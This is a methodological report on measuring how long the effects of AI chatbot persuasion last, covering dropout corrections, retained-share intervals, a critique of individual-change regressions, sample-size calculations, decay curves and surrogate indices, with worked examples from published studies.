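Records from the ordinary follow-up can also help narrow Lee's bounds. Ghanem and colleagues' 2022 paper describes a method that uses the number of calls it took to get an answer, provided that researchers randomly vary the maximum number of attempts. In an online study, researchers could randomly vary the number of reminders.

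### Adding new people at the follow-up

A refreshment sample is a group of new people from the same population who answer the questions at the same time as the follow-up. Because they were never in the study, they cannot have dropped out of it. Many large panel surveys include such samples. Deng and colleagues show how to use them to detect and correct attrition bias, but say that few researchers do so.

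Deng and colleagues simulated data in which people's first and second answers both influenced whether they dropped out, then fitted several models to the same data, including the refreshment sample. For some quantities, the 95% intervals from a model that ignored the second answer's influence never contained the true value. A model that allowed both answers to affect dropout was nearly unbiased, but it assumes that they do so separately. This is a problem for studies of belief change, because if people who switch sides are especially likely to leave, dropout depends on the combination of the two answers and the correction can fail.

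In studies of AI conversations, new recruits cannot replace treated participants who do not return, because they did not talk to the chatbot a month earlier. They can only show what people who never had the conversation now believe, so they can serve as a check on the control group.

Even that check is ambiguous. Suppose the new people average 52 and the control returners 54. The control participants who didn't return may have had lower ratings, or answering the question before may have raised the returners' ratings. *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (Okubo, 2026) shows that the data do little to separate these explanations without further assumptions. When 80% of people return and ratings follow a normal distribution, the possible values for the average effect of earlier answering cover a range 0.70 standard deviations wide, or 17.5 points with the standard deviation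 of 25 used here.

Researchers who recruit in batches get a refreshment sample at little extra cost. If a new batch from the same population starts each week, they can use the fifth batch's baseline ratings to check the first batch's control group at its four-week follow-up.

### Keeping people in the study

All of these corrections work better when fewer people are missing. Recent online studies give some idea of what to expect. *Temptation* (2024), an experiment on choices over time, lost 12.6% of participants over ten days, which the researcher considered remarkably low. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (Kostadintcheva, Kuha and Sturgis, 2025) analyzed 34 surveys of a UK panel recruited by random sampling.

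| Study | Time since previous contact | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| *Temptation* | Up to 10 days | 87% |
| Kim and colleagues | At least 4 weeks | 82% |
| Lin and colleagues | More than a month | 84% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 5–10 months | 69% |
| Kostadintcheva and colleagues | 90 days on average | 32–68% per survey, average 50% |

The UK panel represents the population better than volunteers on a commercial platform do, but fewer of its members answer any one survey. Researchers might choose such a panel if they want to estimate an effect in the general public, or a platform whose participants reliably return if they want to find out whether an effect lasts at all.

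Kostadintcheva and colleagues found that panel members were more likely to skip a survey if the previous one was long, if they had not enjoyed it, or if the gap between invitations was longer. These are correlations, but they suggest keeping the first session short and making the control conversation about as long and enjoyable as the persuasive one, since a dull control chat could by itself cause unequal dropout. During a long delay, a brief survey on an unrelated topic could keep people in touch with the study without reminding them of the arguments.

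Evidence on pay is less clear. One study in the review found that the size of the incentive did not affect dropout once researchers accounted for whether people had redeemed it. It still seems sensible to reserve much of the total payment for the follow-up and tell participants this at the start. This makes it harder to present the follow-up as an unrelated study, but researchers can announce "further surveys" without naming the topic.

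For a follow-up after four weeks, an invitation window of about a week is reasonable, as long as both groups receive their invitations on the same schedule. A one-day window loses people who happen to be busy, and a month-long window mixes people at very different delays.

Both groups also need the same reminders, with the same wording and timing. If fewer treated people are returning, sending that group an extra reminder could equalize the return rates but make the groups less comparable, because it would bring back reluctant people from only one of them.

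Researchers need to record what happened to everyone they randomly assigned, including who finished the conversation, who received an invitation, who answered, and after how many reminders. Much of the loss can occur before the first post-test. In the experiment that Samii and colleagues discuss, 986 people were randomly assigned, 478 completed the conversation, and 469 finished the survey afterward. Counting only those who completed the conversation would give a return rate of 98%, even though more than half of the people assigned did not finish the survey.

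## Estimating how much of the effect remains

Researchers commonly calculate the share of the effect that remains in one of two ways, which can give different results for the same follow-up. They can compare the randomly assigned groups right after the conversation and again at the follow-up, or they can check whether the individuals who changed most during the conversation are still furthest from where they started. The second method needs far fewer participants, but it can suggest lasting persuasion even when nobody was persuaded.

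### Dividing one group difference by the other

The group comparison divides the delayed effect by the immediate effect, with both measured in the participants who returned. It is the safer method because it relies only on random assignment.

Both effects are estimates, so the share needs a confidence interval that allows for error in each. The bootstrap is one way to calculate it. A computer draws a new random sample from each group, in which some people appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the share. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each person's immediate and follow-up ratings have to stay together, because an unusually persuadable sample raises both effects.

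The other way, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, is to test every possible share in turn. If the true share is r, then the delayed effect minus r times the immediate effect should be zero, apart from random error. Researchers keep every r that passes this test:

- (delayed − r × immediate)² ≤ 1.96² × (D² − 2rC + r²I²)

D and I are the standard errors of the delayed and immediate effects, and C is the covariance of their errors. Suppose 500 people per group return and ratings have a standard deviation of 20, so that each effect has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the method gives these intervals:

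| Immediate effect | Delayed effect | Retained share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pp | 4 pp | 33% | 14% to 50% |
| 3 pp | 1 pp | 33% | −161% to 112% |
| 2 pp | 0.67 pp | 33% | Every possible value |

The share is the same in each row, but only the first row is informative. When the immediate effect is 2 pp, the data are consistent with a true immediate effect of zero, so the share could take any value. The bootstrap still produces an interval, but that doesn't make the estimate reliable, since a few draws with an immediate effect near zero give shares of several thousand percent. With an immediate effect this small, it is better to report only the delayed effect, in percentage points.

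When the immediate effect is large and precisely estimated, dividing both ends of the delayed effect's interval by the immediate effect gives a good enough approximation of the interval for the share retained. In the 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the delayed effect's interval was 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points and the immediate effect was 12.9 points, which gives a retained share between 3% and 26%.

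### Following each person's change

In Lin and colleagues' US election study, the immediate effect of the AI's arguments for Harris or Trump was only 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. According to the published peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, 1,936 of the 2,306 participants answered the follow-up, on average 41 days later. If a third of the effect remained by then, it would be very hard to detect by comparing groups of that size.

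They therefore fitted a regression to individual changes:

- change from baseline to follow-up = a + b × change from baseline to post-test + c × baseline

The slope b is meant to measure the fraction of the immediate change that lasts, where 1 is all of it and 0 is none. For candidate preference, b was 0.34. Lin and colleagues also compared the randomly assigned groups at the follow-up and estimated that 26% of the original effect remained, which was not statistically different from zero.

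The study also measured other outcomes. The first three percentages in the table below are from the supplement. The last two are the follow-up effects divided by the immediate effects, which were estimated with people who later dropped out included.

| Outcome | Slope | Share by comparing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for Harris or Trump | 0.34 | 26%, not significant |
| Likelihood of voting, Harris supporters | 0.39 | 42%, not significant |
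| Likelihood of voting, Trump supporters | 0.44 | 36%, not significant |
| Would vote for Harris | 0.50 | 97% (3.06 → 2.97 points) |
| Would vote for Trump | 0.63 | 2% (2.22 → 0.04 points) |

In the first three rows the two methods roughly agree. In the last row the slope is the highest, although the difference between the groups had nearly disappeared. The group comparisons are too imprecise to settle which method is right. The interval for the last follow-up effect runs from −2.55 to 2.64, so the whole original effect could have remained. This imprecision also makes the agreement in the first three rows weak support for the slopes.

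Lin and colleagues support the method with simulations of 400 combinations of sample size, effect size, variation between people and true persistence, each run 1,000 times. The slope matched the true persistence on average in every combination. It was statistically significant in 85% of the combinations, while the group comparison at follow-up was significant in 41%.

That would be a strong argument if the simulated participants answered questions the way real ones do. But in the simulations, a participant's post-test answer is their baseline answer plus the effect of the conversation. Only the follow-up answers include random error, so any change between baseline and post-test is persuasion by construction.

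This matters because most of the method's extra power comes from differences between individuals. With mid-range values for the simulated effects, the difference between the two groups accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in immediate change. The regression mainly tests whether the rest of that variation lasts, and in real data much of it could be error.

### How the slope behaves when nobody changes their mind

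A participant whose preference is really 60 might carelessly answer 50 at baseline, then 60 after the conversation and 60 again a month later. In the regression, they would count as someone who moved 10 points and stayed there, even though they never changed their mind.

The size of this problem can be calculated. (The calculation is new to this report and does not come from Lin and colleagues.) Suppose no one's belief changes, and each of the three answers is the person's true belief, with variance V, plus an independent random error, with variance E.

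1. The slope b equals the weight on the post-test answer when researchers predict the follow-up answer from the baseline and post-test answers. Subtracting the baseline from both answers changes only the baseline's own coefficient.
2. The baseline and post-test answers are equally good measures of the same unmoved belief, so the best prediction uses their average.
3. Averaging two answers halves the error variance, so the average has a variance of V + E/2. Only the V part helps to predict the follow-up answer. The weight on the average is therefore V ÷ (V + E/2), which is the same as 2V ÷ (2V + E).
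4. Each answer makes up half of the average and gets half of the weight.

- slope with no persuasion = V ÷ (2V + E)

With V = 1 and E = 0.2, the slope is 1 ÷ 2.2, or 0.45. Researchers would report that 45% of the change had lasted, although there was no real change. A more reliable question doesn't help in this case. As the error shrinks, the slope rises towards 0.5, because the few measured changes that remain are still all error.

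Lin and colleagues controlled for the baseline so that the relationship between immediate and later change would not be a statistical artifact. Without that control, error alone gives a slope of exactly 0.5, because half of the variance in the immediate change comes from the baseline error, which is also part of the later change. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction at all* (2025) describes the same link between a first measurement and any change calculated from it. Controlling for the baseline does little to fix this, because the recorded baseline also contains the error.

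Their supplement also gives slopes without the control. For the four outcomes other than candidate preference, they are 0.55, 0.56, 0.54 and 0.67. The intervals for the first three include 0.5, the value for pure error. (The figure for candidate preference is 0.72, but it and its interval are identical to the result of a different analysis on the same page, so it may be a copying mistake.)

Real data will contain both persuasion and error. Suppose true preferences have a standard deviation of 40, which is plausible when many people are close to 0 or 100. Let the error in each answer have a standard deviation of 6, and let the effect of the conversation vary between people with a standard deviation of 6 as well. The regression, with its control for baseline, then gives:

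| Share of the persuasion that really lasts | Slope |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| Half | 0.50 |
| All | 0.66 |

Error pulls the slope towards 0.5, so the method overstates persistence when most of an effect has gone and understates it when nearly all of it has lasted. The slope in the first row is very close to the 0.34 in the election study. A slope of 0.34 is therefore compatible with no lasting persuasion, and its narrow interval (0.23 to 0.44) doesn't rule that out. The match doesn't prove that the AI's effect vanished, because the inputs are invented.

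A reliable question helps once there is some real persuasion to measure, because the slope approaches the true share as the error becomes small compared with the variation in the conversation's effects. The error can be small compared with the differences between Harris and Trump supporters but still large compared with that variation. An experiment with weak persuasion therefore has this problem even if its question is very reliable by ordinary standards, and researchers are most tempted to use the regression when persuasion is weak.

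Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational. They argue that confounding is very unlikely, because a confounder would have to change a person in the roughly eight minutes between the baseline and the post-test and still be affecting them a month later. This is a reasonable answer to worries about outside events, but it does not rule out confounding from careless baseline answers, which doesn't depend on anything happening in those eight minutes.

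They also run a mediation analysis, which multiplies the slope by the immediate difference between the groups, and get a statistically significant 0.82 points for candidate preference. Unlike the immediate difference, the slope is not a randomized estimate. If error alone produced the slope, the product would still be positive and could still be significant. They compare their approach to using surrogates, early measurements that stand in for later outcomes, which also requires strong assumptions.

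### What reviewers and later researchers said

No referee in the peer-review file raises the problem of error in the answers. Most of their statistical criticism concerns the number of outcomes tested. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who signed their report, wrote that they were not comfortable fully evaluating the techniques used in the simulations, and suggested that a replication specialist or statistical expert look at them. In reply, Lin and colleagues thanked the two referees for reviewing the code and said they had made the repository easier to use. The file contains no report from such a specialist.

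The method has since spread beyond chatbots. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) used it in a field experiment with 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had previously engaged with ethnic hate speech. For 20 weeks, users in the treatment group could receive videos of Nigerian celebrities asking people to stop posting hate. Hate posts fell by 2.5% compared with the control group (p = 0.032), and the paper reports that about 75% of this reduction persisted over the following four months.

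The 75% is a slope of 0.751 with a standard error of 0.004, which implies an interval of roughly 74% to 76%. But the p-value for the reduction itself implies that the reduction could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 4.8%. Researchers who can barely tell whether there was an effect cannot know what share of it remains to within one percentage point. They can be that precise only about whether users who posted less than expected during the campaign also posted less than expected afterward. People who lost interest in politics or began using X less would show this pattern even if they never saw a video.

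In their supplement, Jahani and colleagues write each user's posting during the campaign as the sum of earlier habits, the effect of the campaign and everything else. They assume a fraction of the campaign's effect remains afterward, and estimate that fraction by regressing later posting on posting during the campaign. This works only if "everything else" lasts at the same rate as the campaign's effect, which random assignment does not ensure. Jahani and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues' simulations in support, but do not state or discuss this assumption.

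### Using the control group as a check

Researchers could settle much of this by running the same regression on people who had a control conversation. Nobody tried to persuade these people, so their slope can't reflect lasting persuasion. If it is around 0.4, a slope of 0.4 in the treated group is poor evidence of lasting persuasion. If it is close to zero, the objection is weak for that dataset.

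Lin and colleagues could not do this in the US study, because every participant talked to an AI that supported one of the candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues could do it with their 2026 data, since people who had a neutral chat also rated the policy before the chat, after it and months later.

Subtracting the control group's slope from the treated group's would be too crude, because persuasion changes how much of the variation is error. It is better to subtract the ingredients of the slope (this formula, too, is new here):

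- share that lasts = (treated covariance − control covariance) ÷ (treated variance − control variance)

The variance is of people's immediate changes, and the covariance is between those changes and their changes from baseline to follow-up. In the example where error and persuasion each have a standard deviation of 6 and none of the persuasion lasts, the covariance is 36 in both groups, while the variance is 108 in the treated group and 72 in the control group. Dividing the difference in covariance by the difference in variance gives 0 ÷ 36, or zero, which is correct. Using the treated group's slope alone would give 36 ÷ 108, as if a third of the persuasion had lasted.

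This correction assumes that answers contain equally large errors in both groups and that beliefs otherwise drift in the same way. It becomes unstable if the conversation moves everyone by about the same amount, because the two variances are then nearly equal. It also measures something slightly different from the retained share, since it includes people whom the chatbot drove further from its position. It therefore works best as a check on the group comparison.

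### How many people a follow-up needs

If the regression is unreliable, researchers are left with the group comparison and its appetite for participants. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is about:

- n = 15.7 × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the effect the researchers want to detect. The constant 15.7 gives them an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. It equals 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance.

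The table uses a standard deviation of 20. The first and last effects come from Hackenburg and colleagues (2026). The middle one is what would remain if 40% of the effect lasted, roughly the share that Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found after one month.

| Effect to detect | People per group at the follow-up | People per group at the start, if 70% return |
|---|---|---|
| 12.9 pp (immediate) | 38 | 55 |
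| 5.16 pp (40% left) | 236 | 338 |
| 1.9 pp (after about ten months) | 1,740 | 2,486 |

The effect is squared in the formula, so detecting half of an effect takes four times as many people, and detecting the last 1.9 points takes 46 times as many as detecting the original 12.9. With a standard deviation of 25 instead of 20, all the required sample sizes would be 56% higher. In the election study, a third of the effect would be less than 1 pp, and detecting it would take more than 6,280 people per group before any adjustment for baseline.

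A study that is large enough to detect its immediate effect can therefore be far too small for its follow-up. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports that at least 35 people were needed to detect an effect of half a standard deviation by comparing each person's responses to two chatbots. The study had 47 people at the follow-up, but if only a third of an effect that size had remained, it would have needed about 315, nine times the minimum.

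Detecting a delayed effect takes fewer people than measuring the retained share precisely. With 236 people per group and a delayed effect of 5.16 percentage points, the margin of error is about 3.6 points. Even if the immediate effect were known exactly, the retained share could be anywhere from 12% to 68%. Estimating the share to within 10 percentage points would take about 1,850 people per group.

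### Getting more from each participant

Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by asking for a baseline rating and adjusting for it. If the baseline and follow-up ratings have a correlation of ρ, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.8 reduces the required sample from 1,740 people per group to about 630, and a correlation of 0.6 reduces it to about 1,110. The correlation usually falls over time, so a baseline helps less with a follow-up at ten months than at one week.

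Error in the baseline answer does little harm here, though it causes serious problems in the regression on individual changes. *Counterfactual Uncertainty Quantification of Factual Estimand of Efficacy* (2024), a paper on clinical trials, shows that a noisy baseline weakens its own coefficient but leaves the estimated average effect of a treatment unbiased. The adjustment still reduces the number of participants needed, but by less than it would with a perfect baseline.

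Researchers should not adjust the delayed effect for the immediate post-test in the same way, even though it correlates highly with the follow-up, because the conversation has already changed the post-test rating. Adjusting for it would mean comparing treated and control participants who gave the same post-test answer, which would remove much of the effect they are trying to measure.

Asking several questions about the same belief also helps, because errors partly cancel when researchers average the answers. Suppose that of a total variance of 400 in one question, 300 reflects true belief and 100 is error. Averaging four such questions cuts the error to 25. If true beliefs at baseline and follow-up have a correlation of 0.9, the number of people needed per group to detect 1.9 pp changes as follows:

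| | No baseline | Adjusted for baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 1,740 | 950 |
| Four questions | 1,410 | 440 |

On their own, the extra questions reduce the required sample by only about a fifth, because most of the remaining variation is real disagreement between people. A baseline accounts for much of that disagreement, so using both reduces the required sample by three-quarters.

These savings depend on choosing questions whose answers the conversation shifts by about the same amount. If a chatbot argues that rent control reduces homelessness and one of the four questions asks about landlords' rights, answers to that question may barely change, and including it in the average would shrink the measured effect along with the error. Researchers can test this in a small pilot with only an immediate post-test. A few dozen people per group may be enough.

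## Decay curves and predicting a later effect from earlier ones

Researchers who have measured an effect one month after a conversation need a decay curve to estimate how much of it will be left after a year. The curve gives the size of the effect as a function of the time since the conversation. Two standard curves that agree exactly at one month can differ by a factor of more than 2,000 at ten months.

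### Three curves

In these formulas, E₀ is the immediate effect and t is the number of days since the conversation.

- exponential: E(t) = E₀ × e^(−kt)
- power law: E(t) = E₀ × (1 + t)^(−b)
- exponential with a floor: E(t) = E₀ × [f + (1 − f) × e^(−kt)]

On an exponential curve, the effect loses the same proportion of its current size every day. It therefore has a constant half-life of 0.693 ÷ k, where k is the decay constant. If an effect of 12 points falls to 6 in three weeks, it falls to 3 in the next three.

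A power law falls steeply at first and then flattens, much like the forgetting curves described earlier, so its half-life keeps getting longer. With b = 0.274, half the effect is gone after 11.5 days, but the next halving takes 144 days. A half-life reported for a power law therefore means little without a starting point.

The third curve divides the effect into a share f that never fades and a remainder that fades exponentially. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, expect roughly this mixture from political messages. They argue that most people form an opinion from whatever they remember when asked, so the effect disappears as they forget the message, while a few update a stored judgment as they listen. Demand effects could also produce this shape. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* gives demand effects and forgetting as competing explanations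 for fading. Demand effects would probably produce a sudden drop followed by a flat line, and forgetting a longer decline.

### One follow-up fits every curve

Take 39% at 30 days, the midpoint of the two one-month shares in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study. This gives:

- exponential: k = −ln(0.39) ÷ 30 = 0.0314, so the half-life is 0.693 ÷ 0.0314 = 22 days
- power law: b = −ln(0.39) ÷ ln(31) = 0.274

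Each of these curves has one unknown, and a single follow-up is just enough to determine it, so both pass exactly through 39%. The curve with a floor has two unknowns, so many versions of it fit. The floor could be 14%, with a half-life of 17 days for the rest, or 30%, with a half-life of 10 days. The retained shares would then be:

| Curve | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
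| Exponential | 97% | 80% | 39% | 6% | Under 0.01% |
| Exponential with a 14% floor | 97% | 78% | 39% | 16% | 14% |
| Power law | 83% | 57% | 39% | 29% | 21% |

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 follow-up, at a median of ten months, found that about 14% of the initial effect remained, with a rough range of 3% to 26%. The power law's prediction of 21% is within that range, but the exponential's is far below it. An exponential curve would need 70% of the effect to remain at 30 days to leave even 3% at 300 days. The curve with a floor matches the 14% only because its floor was set at that value.

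This doesn't show that AI persuasion follows a power law. The two figures come from different studies, which used different models and prompts, and the later figure combines delays of five to ten months. If the newer conversations had longer-lasting effects, an exponential with a half-life of 106 days would also leave 14%.

The power law's prediction is also uncertain because it depends on the unit of time. The 1 in the formula stands for one unit, here a day. If t is in weeks, a power law through the same 39% predicts 12% at 300 days, and if t is in hours, it predicts 28%. Researchers can estimate this time scale as well, but that adds a second unknown.

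A mixture of exponentials can also look like a flatter curve. Suppose 60% of an effect has a half-life of one week and the other 40% has a half-life of 200 days. That leaves 39% at 30 days and 14% at 300 days, with no floor. After two years only 3% would remain, whereas the curve with the 14% floor would still be at 14%. Averaging across people whose effects fade at different speeds also produces a mixture, so the average curve may not describe any individual in the study.

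### What studies of other persuasion have measured

The effects of political advertising show some of the fastest decay on record. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with about $2 million of television and radio ads for a US governor seeking re-election in 2006. The researchers randomly assigned when television advertising began in each media market and how much of it ran, and tracked opinion with a telephone poll. According to Hill and colleagues, a week with about ten ad viewings per household moved voters by about five points, with no evidence that the effect lasted into the following week. The analysis grouped ads by week, so it can't show whether the effect lasted one day or six.

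Hill and colleagues tried to estimate the curve itself. They used interviews with about 12,000 Americans in the two months before the 2000 presidential election, with a new sample every day, and counted the ads in each person's market on the day of the interview and each of the previous 42 days. From the same data, the exponential curve gave a half-life of 11 days and the power law a half-life of 2 days. (The decay rate in their table gives just under 10 days for the exponential.)

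The curves fit the data almost equally well. Hill and colleagues compared them by log likelihood, on which a higher score means a better fit. The exponential scored −7,831.6, the power law −7,830.5, and an exponential with t replaced by its square root −7,830.3. They preferred the last two, which flatten, because a cruder comparison had shown the same pattern, in which an ad on the day of the interview had 38 times the impact of one from the previous six weeks. They summarize the half-life as about four days, with 5% to 10% of the impact left after six weeks.

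In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the advertising's effect had a half-life of only one to two days, and the study found no sign of an effect after about five days. Unlike Gerber and colleagues' experiment, the study did not randomize the advertising, so other campaign activity that rose and fell with the ads could distort the curves.

The effects of canvassing can last much longer. In a 2016 field experiment in South Florida, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla had canvassers talk with voters at their doors for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people. They surveyed the voters after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months, and the reduction in prejudice was still present at three months. But in a briefing on ordinary election campaigning, the same researchers warn that voters have often forgotten early persuasion by Election Day. The delay alone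 can't explain the difference, so a half-life measured for one kind of persuasion is a poor guide to how long another will last.

*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people over five waves to study messages about climate change, which allows the earlier exercise to be repeated within a single study. After a single message, 32% of the effect remained at one week and 6% to 8% at eight weeks. An exponential curve through the one-week figure predicts 0.01% at eight weeks, and a power law predicts 11%. The observed figure was again between the two and much closer to the power law. The comparison is rough because the study describes the eight-week figure as the share of individuals who remained persuaded, which may differ from the share of the average effect that remained.

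Seeing a number can shift people's estimates for more than a week, even when no argument supports it. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025), in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, asked people in Israel whether the chance of a recession was higher or lower than either 10% or 80%, then asked for their own estimate. Those who saw the high number gave estimates 16.09 percentage points higher. An average of 8.8 days later, 895 of the 1,257 participants answered again without a number to compare, and the gap was 4.71 points, or 29% of its original size. On a second question, about household giving to charity, typical estimates in the high-number group were nearly seven times as large as in the low-number group at first and about twice as large at the follow-up.

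The anchoring effect was similar in people who answered after 5–9 days and those who answered after 10–14 days. An exponential curve fitted to the recession result would predict a drop of about 40% between the two groups, and a power law a drop of about 20%, so the similarity favors a flatter curve. But the follow-up effect is too imprecise, with an interval of roughly 1 to 8 pp, for splitting the sample in two to show which curve is right. The delays also depended on when participants answered each survey, and people who answer promptly may differ from those who don't in ways that could hide a decline.

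### Choosing the delays

To test the shape of a decay curve, a study needs more follow-ups than the curve has unknowns. Two follow-ups are enough to test an exponential or a simple power law. A curve with a floor needs at least three, because two are only enough to fit it and leave no data to check the fit.

If effects fade fastest at first, the waves should be close together early on and further apart later. One day, one week, one month and three months is a reasonable schedule, with a final wave at ten months or a year if the sample is large enough. Evenly spaced monthly waves would miss the steep early decline and spend most of the money on later months, when little changes.

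The table of retained shares also shows which follow-up waves can be used to distinguish the curves. Suppose the immediate effect is 12 pp and ratings have a standard deviation of 20. After seven days, the remaining effect is 9.6 pp under the exponential and 6.8 pp under the power law. By the sample-size formula given earlier, distinguishing these would take about 770 people per group. After 90 days, the effect is 1.9 pp under the curve with a floor and 3.5 pp under the power law, and distinguishing these would take about 2,600 per group. At 30 days, no sample would be large enough because all three curves give the same effect.

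Researchers interested in the effect on a known date should measure it on that date rather than predict it from a decay curve. If people vote three weeks after talking to a chatbot, a follow-up at three weeks directly measures the effect at the time of the vote. When there are follow-ups both before and after the date of interest, the choice of curve makes little difference to the estimate for that date.

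Randomly assigning each person to one delay, as in the design described earlier that avoids retest effects, stops differences between prompt and slow repliers from affecting who ends up at which delay. But splitting people across delays makes each group smaller. With 6,000 returning participants, three delays and two conversations, each comparison has only 1,000 people per group. Dropout can still rise with the delay, so the immediate effect has to be calculated separately for each delay, from the people who returned for it.

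News between waves is harder to deal with. Subtracting the control group's average removes the influence of an event only if the event moves both groups equally. Suppose that after a conversation about rent control, the treated group averages 60 and the control group 50. Two weeks later, a scandal over rents puts the same arguments in the news, and the averages move to 61 and 57. The effect has fallen from 10 points to 4 because the control group has now heard the arguments too, even though the treated group has forgotten nothing.

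When everyone has the conversation in the same week, such an event looks like a bend in the decay curve. Researchers can avoid this by recruiting in batches over six or eight weeks, so that the one-month follow-ups fall on many different dates. If the effect drops on the same date in every batch, the news is a likely cause. If it drops at the same delay after the conversation, whatever the date, ordinary decay is more likely. Spreading the conversations over many issues also helps, because one event rarely affects them all. Hill and colleagues handled streaks of good and bad news similarly, by estimating a separate average for each week of the campaign.

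### Learning the link from past data

A decay curve predicts the delayed effect from time alone. Researchers can also predict it from several early measurements, called surrogates, if past studies show how those measurements relate to later beliefs.

The simplest way to predict a later effect is to multiply the early effect by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of how companies predict the long-run results of their experiments, calls this an "autosurrogate." For example, an AI developer might measure an immediate effect of 12 percentage points and multiply it by 39% to predict the effect at one month.

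*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general method. It requires a new experiment with early measurements, plus an older dataset with both early measurements and the late outcome.

1. In the old data, estimate the average late outcome among people with given early measurements S and starting characteristics X. This prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment.
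3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's.

In symbols, with Y for the late outcome:

- index(s, x) = average of Y in the old data among people with S = s and X = x
- predicted delayed effect = average index of treated people − average index of control people

If the relationships are linear, the second line becomes a weighted sum:

- predicted delayed effect = γ₁ × effect on the first early measure + γ₂ × effect on the second + …

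The weights γ come from a regression on the old data. In a hypothetical example, each extra point of belief after one week predicts 0.35 more points after six months, and each extra reason a person can list in favor of the policy predicts another 0.5 points. If a new chatbot raises one-week belief by 8 pp and the number of reasons by 1.2, the predicted six-month effect is 0.35 × 8 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 3.4 pp.

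The method relies on three assumptions. One is that people in the new experiment were assigned to their conversations at random, or effectively at random after accounting for their starting characteristics. Researchers can ensure this themselves.

Surrogacy means that, given someone's early measurements and starting characteristics, knowing which conversation they had doesn't help predict the late outcome. If surrogacy holds, two similar people who both rate a policy at 60 after one week, and can list the same reasons, have the same expected rating after six months, even if a chatbot persuaded one of them and the other thought so all along.

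Comparability means that the same early answers predict the same late belief in the old data and in the new experiment. It fails if the old data come from a quiet year and the new experiment runs during an election, or if people in the old study answered extra surveys that reminded them of the arguments.

Athey and colleagues prove that researchers can't refute any of these assumptions with the two datasets alone. To test surrogacy, researchers need one study that records the treatment, the early measurements and the late outcome. They can then check whether the treatment still predicts the late outcome after accounting for the early measurements.

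### A test with job training

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian program that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, the treated group had 4,405 people and the control group had 1,040. Over nine years the program raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues hid the late Riverside results and learned the link between early and late employment from 13,725 people in three other places.

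| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 pp | 1.1 pp |
| 3 | 10.4 pp | 4.2 pp |
| 6 | 11.7 pp | 6.1 pp |

With a year and a half of data, the index gave an estimate very close to the nine-year result, while assuming that the early effect would continue would have given one nearly twice as large. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar result from a commercial test, in which index estimates based on the first month of data were indistinguishable from the effect on actual 18-month revenue.

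Beliefs are harder to predict this way than employment. Employment records are fairly accurate, but belief ratings contain the kind of random error that undermines the regression slope in Lin and colleagues' election study. An index built from people nobody tried to persuade could also reflect the stability of their existing opinions, which may differ from the stability of opinions that a chatbot has just changed.

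*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives a general version of this warning. A surrogate index can overestimate the long-term effect when a hidden cause affects both the early and late outcomes. The estimate can even have the wrong sign, for example when a change raises early engagement with a service but lowers the number of people who stay.

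A safer way to learn how early effects relate to delayed ones is to compare whole experiments. Each past experiment provides one early effect and one delayed effect, both from random assignment, and researchers examine how well the first predicts the second. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) develops this approach for clinical trials, using the index as the early measure. This is difficult for AI persuasion because there are only about ten follow-ups, and they differ in topic, model, delay and control group. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a "library" of indices that have worked in several studies. For AI conversations, that would require many experiments with the same early questions and the same late wave.

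### When a new model persuades differently

An index can fail on the systems that most need testing. Athey and colleagues illustrate this with advertising. If past ads were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait ad can raise clicks without raising interest, so an index based on clicks alone would overestimate sales. Adding the time people spend on the website to the index reduces the error, because clickbait is less likely to increase that time.

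Suppose a developer's past models persuaded people with many factual claims, and 40% of the one-week effect remained after six months. A new model persuades by becoming a trusted companion. Its one-week effect is also 8 pp, so the index predicts 3.2 pp at six months. The true figure might be 1 pp if people's agreement depends on a temporary fondness for the chatbot, or 7 pp if they have come to see the view as part of who they are. Underestimating the effect is the worse error for a safety test, because the developer would release a model with more than twice the expected lasting influence.

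Political ads have shown this kind of reversal. In Hill and colleagues' simulations, a two-to-one advertising advantage shifted same-day votes by about 2.5 points in state and congressional races and 0.5 points in the presidential race, but ads from ten or more days earlier had more remaining influence in the presidential race. An autosurrogate based on same-day effects would therefore have ranked the two types of race in the wrong order for lasting effects.

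The job-training result is more encouraging. Riverside told people to take any job they could find, while the other places put more emphasis on training, so the index carried over to a somewhat different approach. But this required more than a year of early data. With only one quarter's data, the index predicted 1.1 percentage points instead of 6.4.

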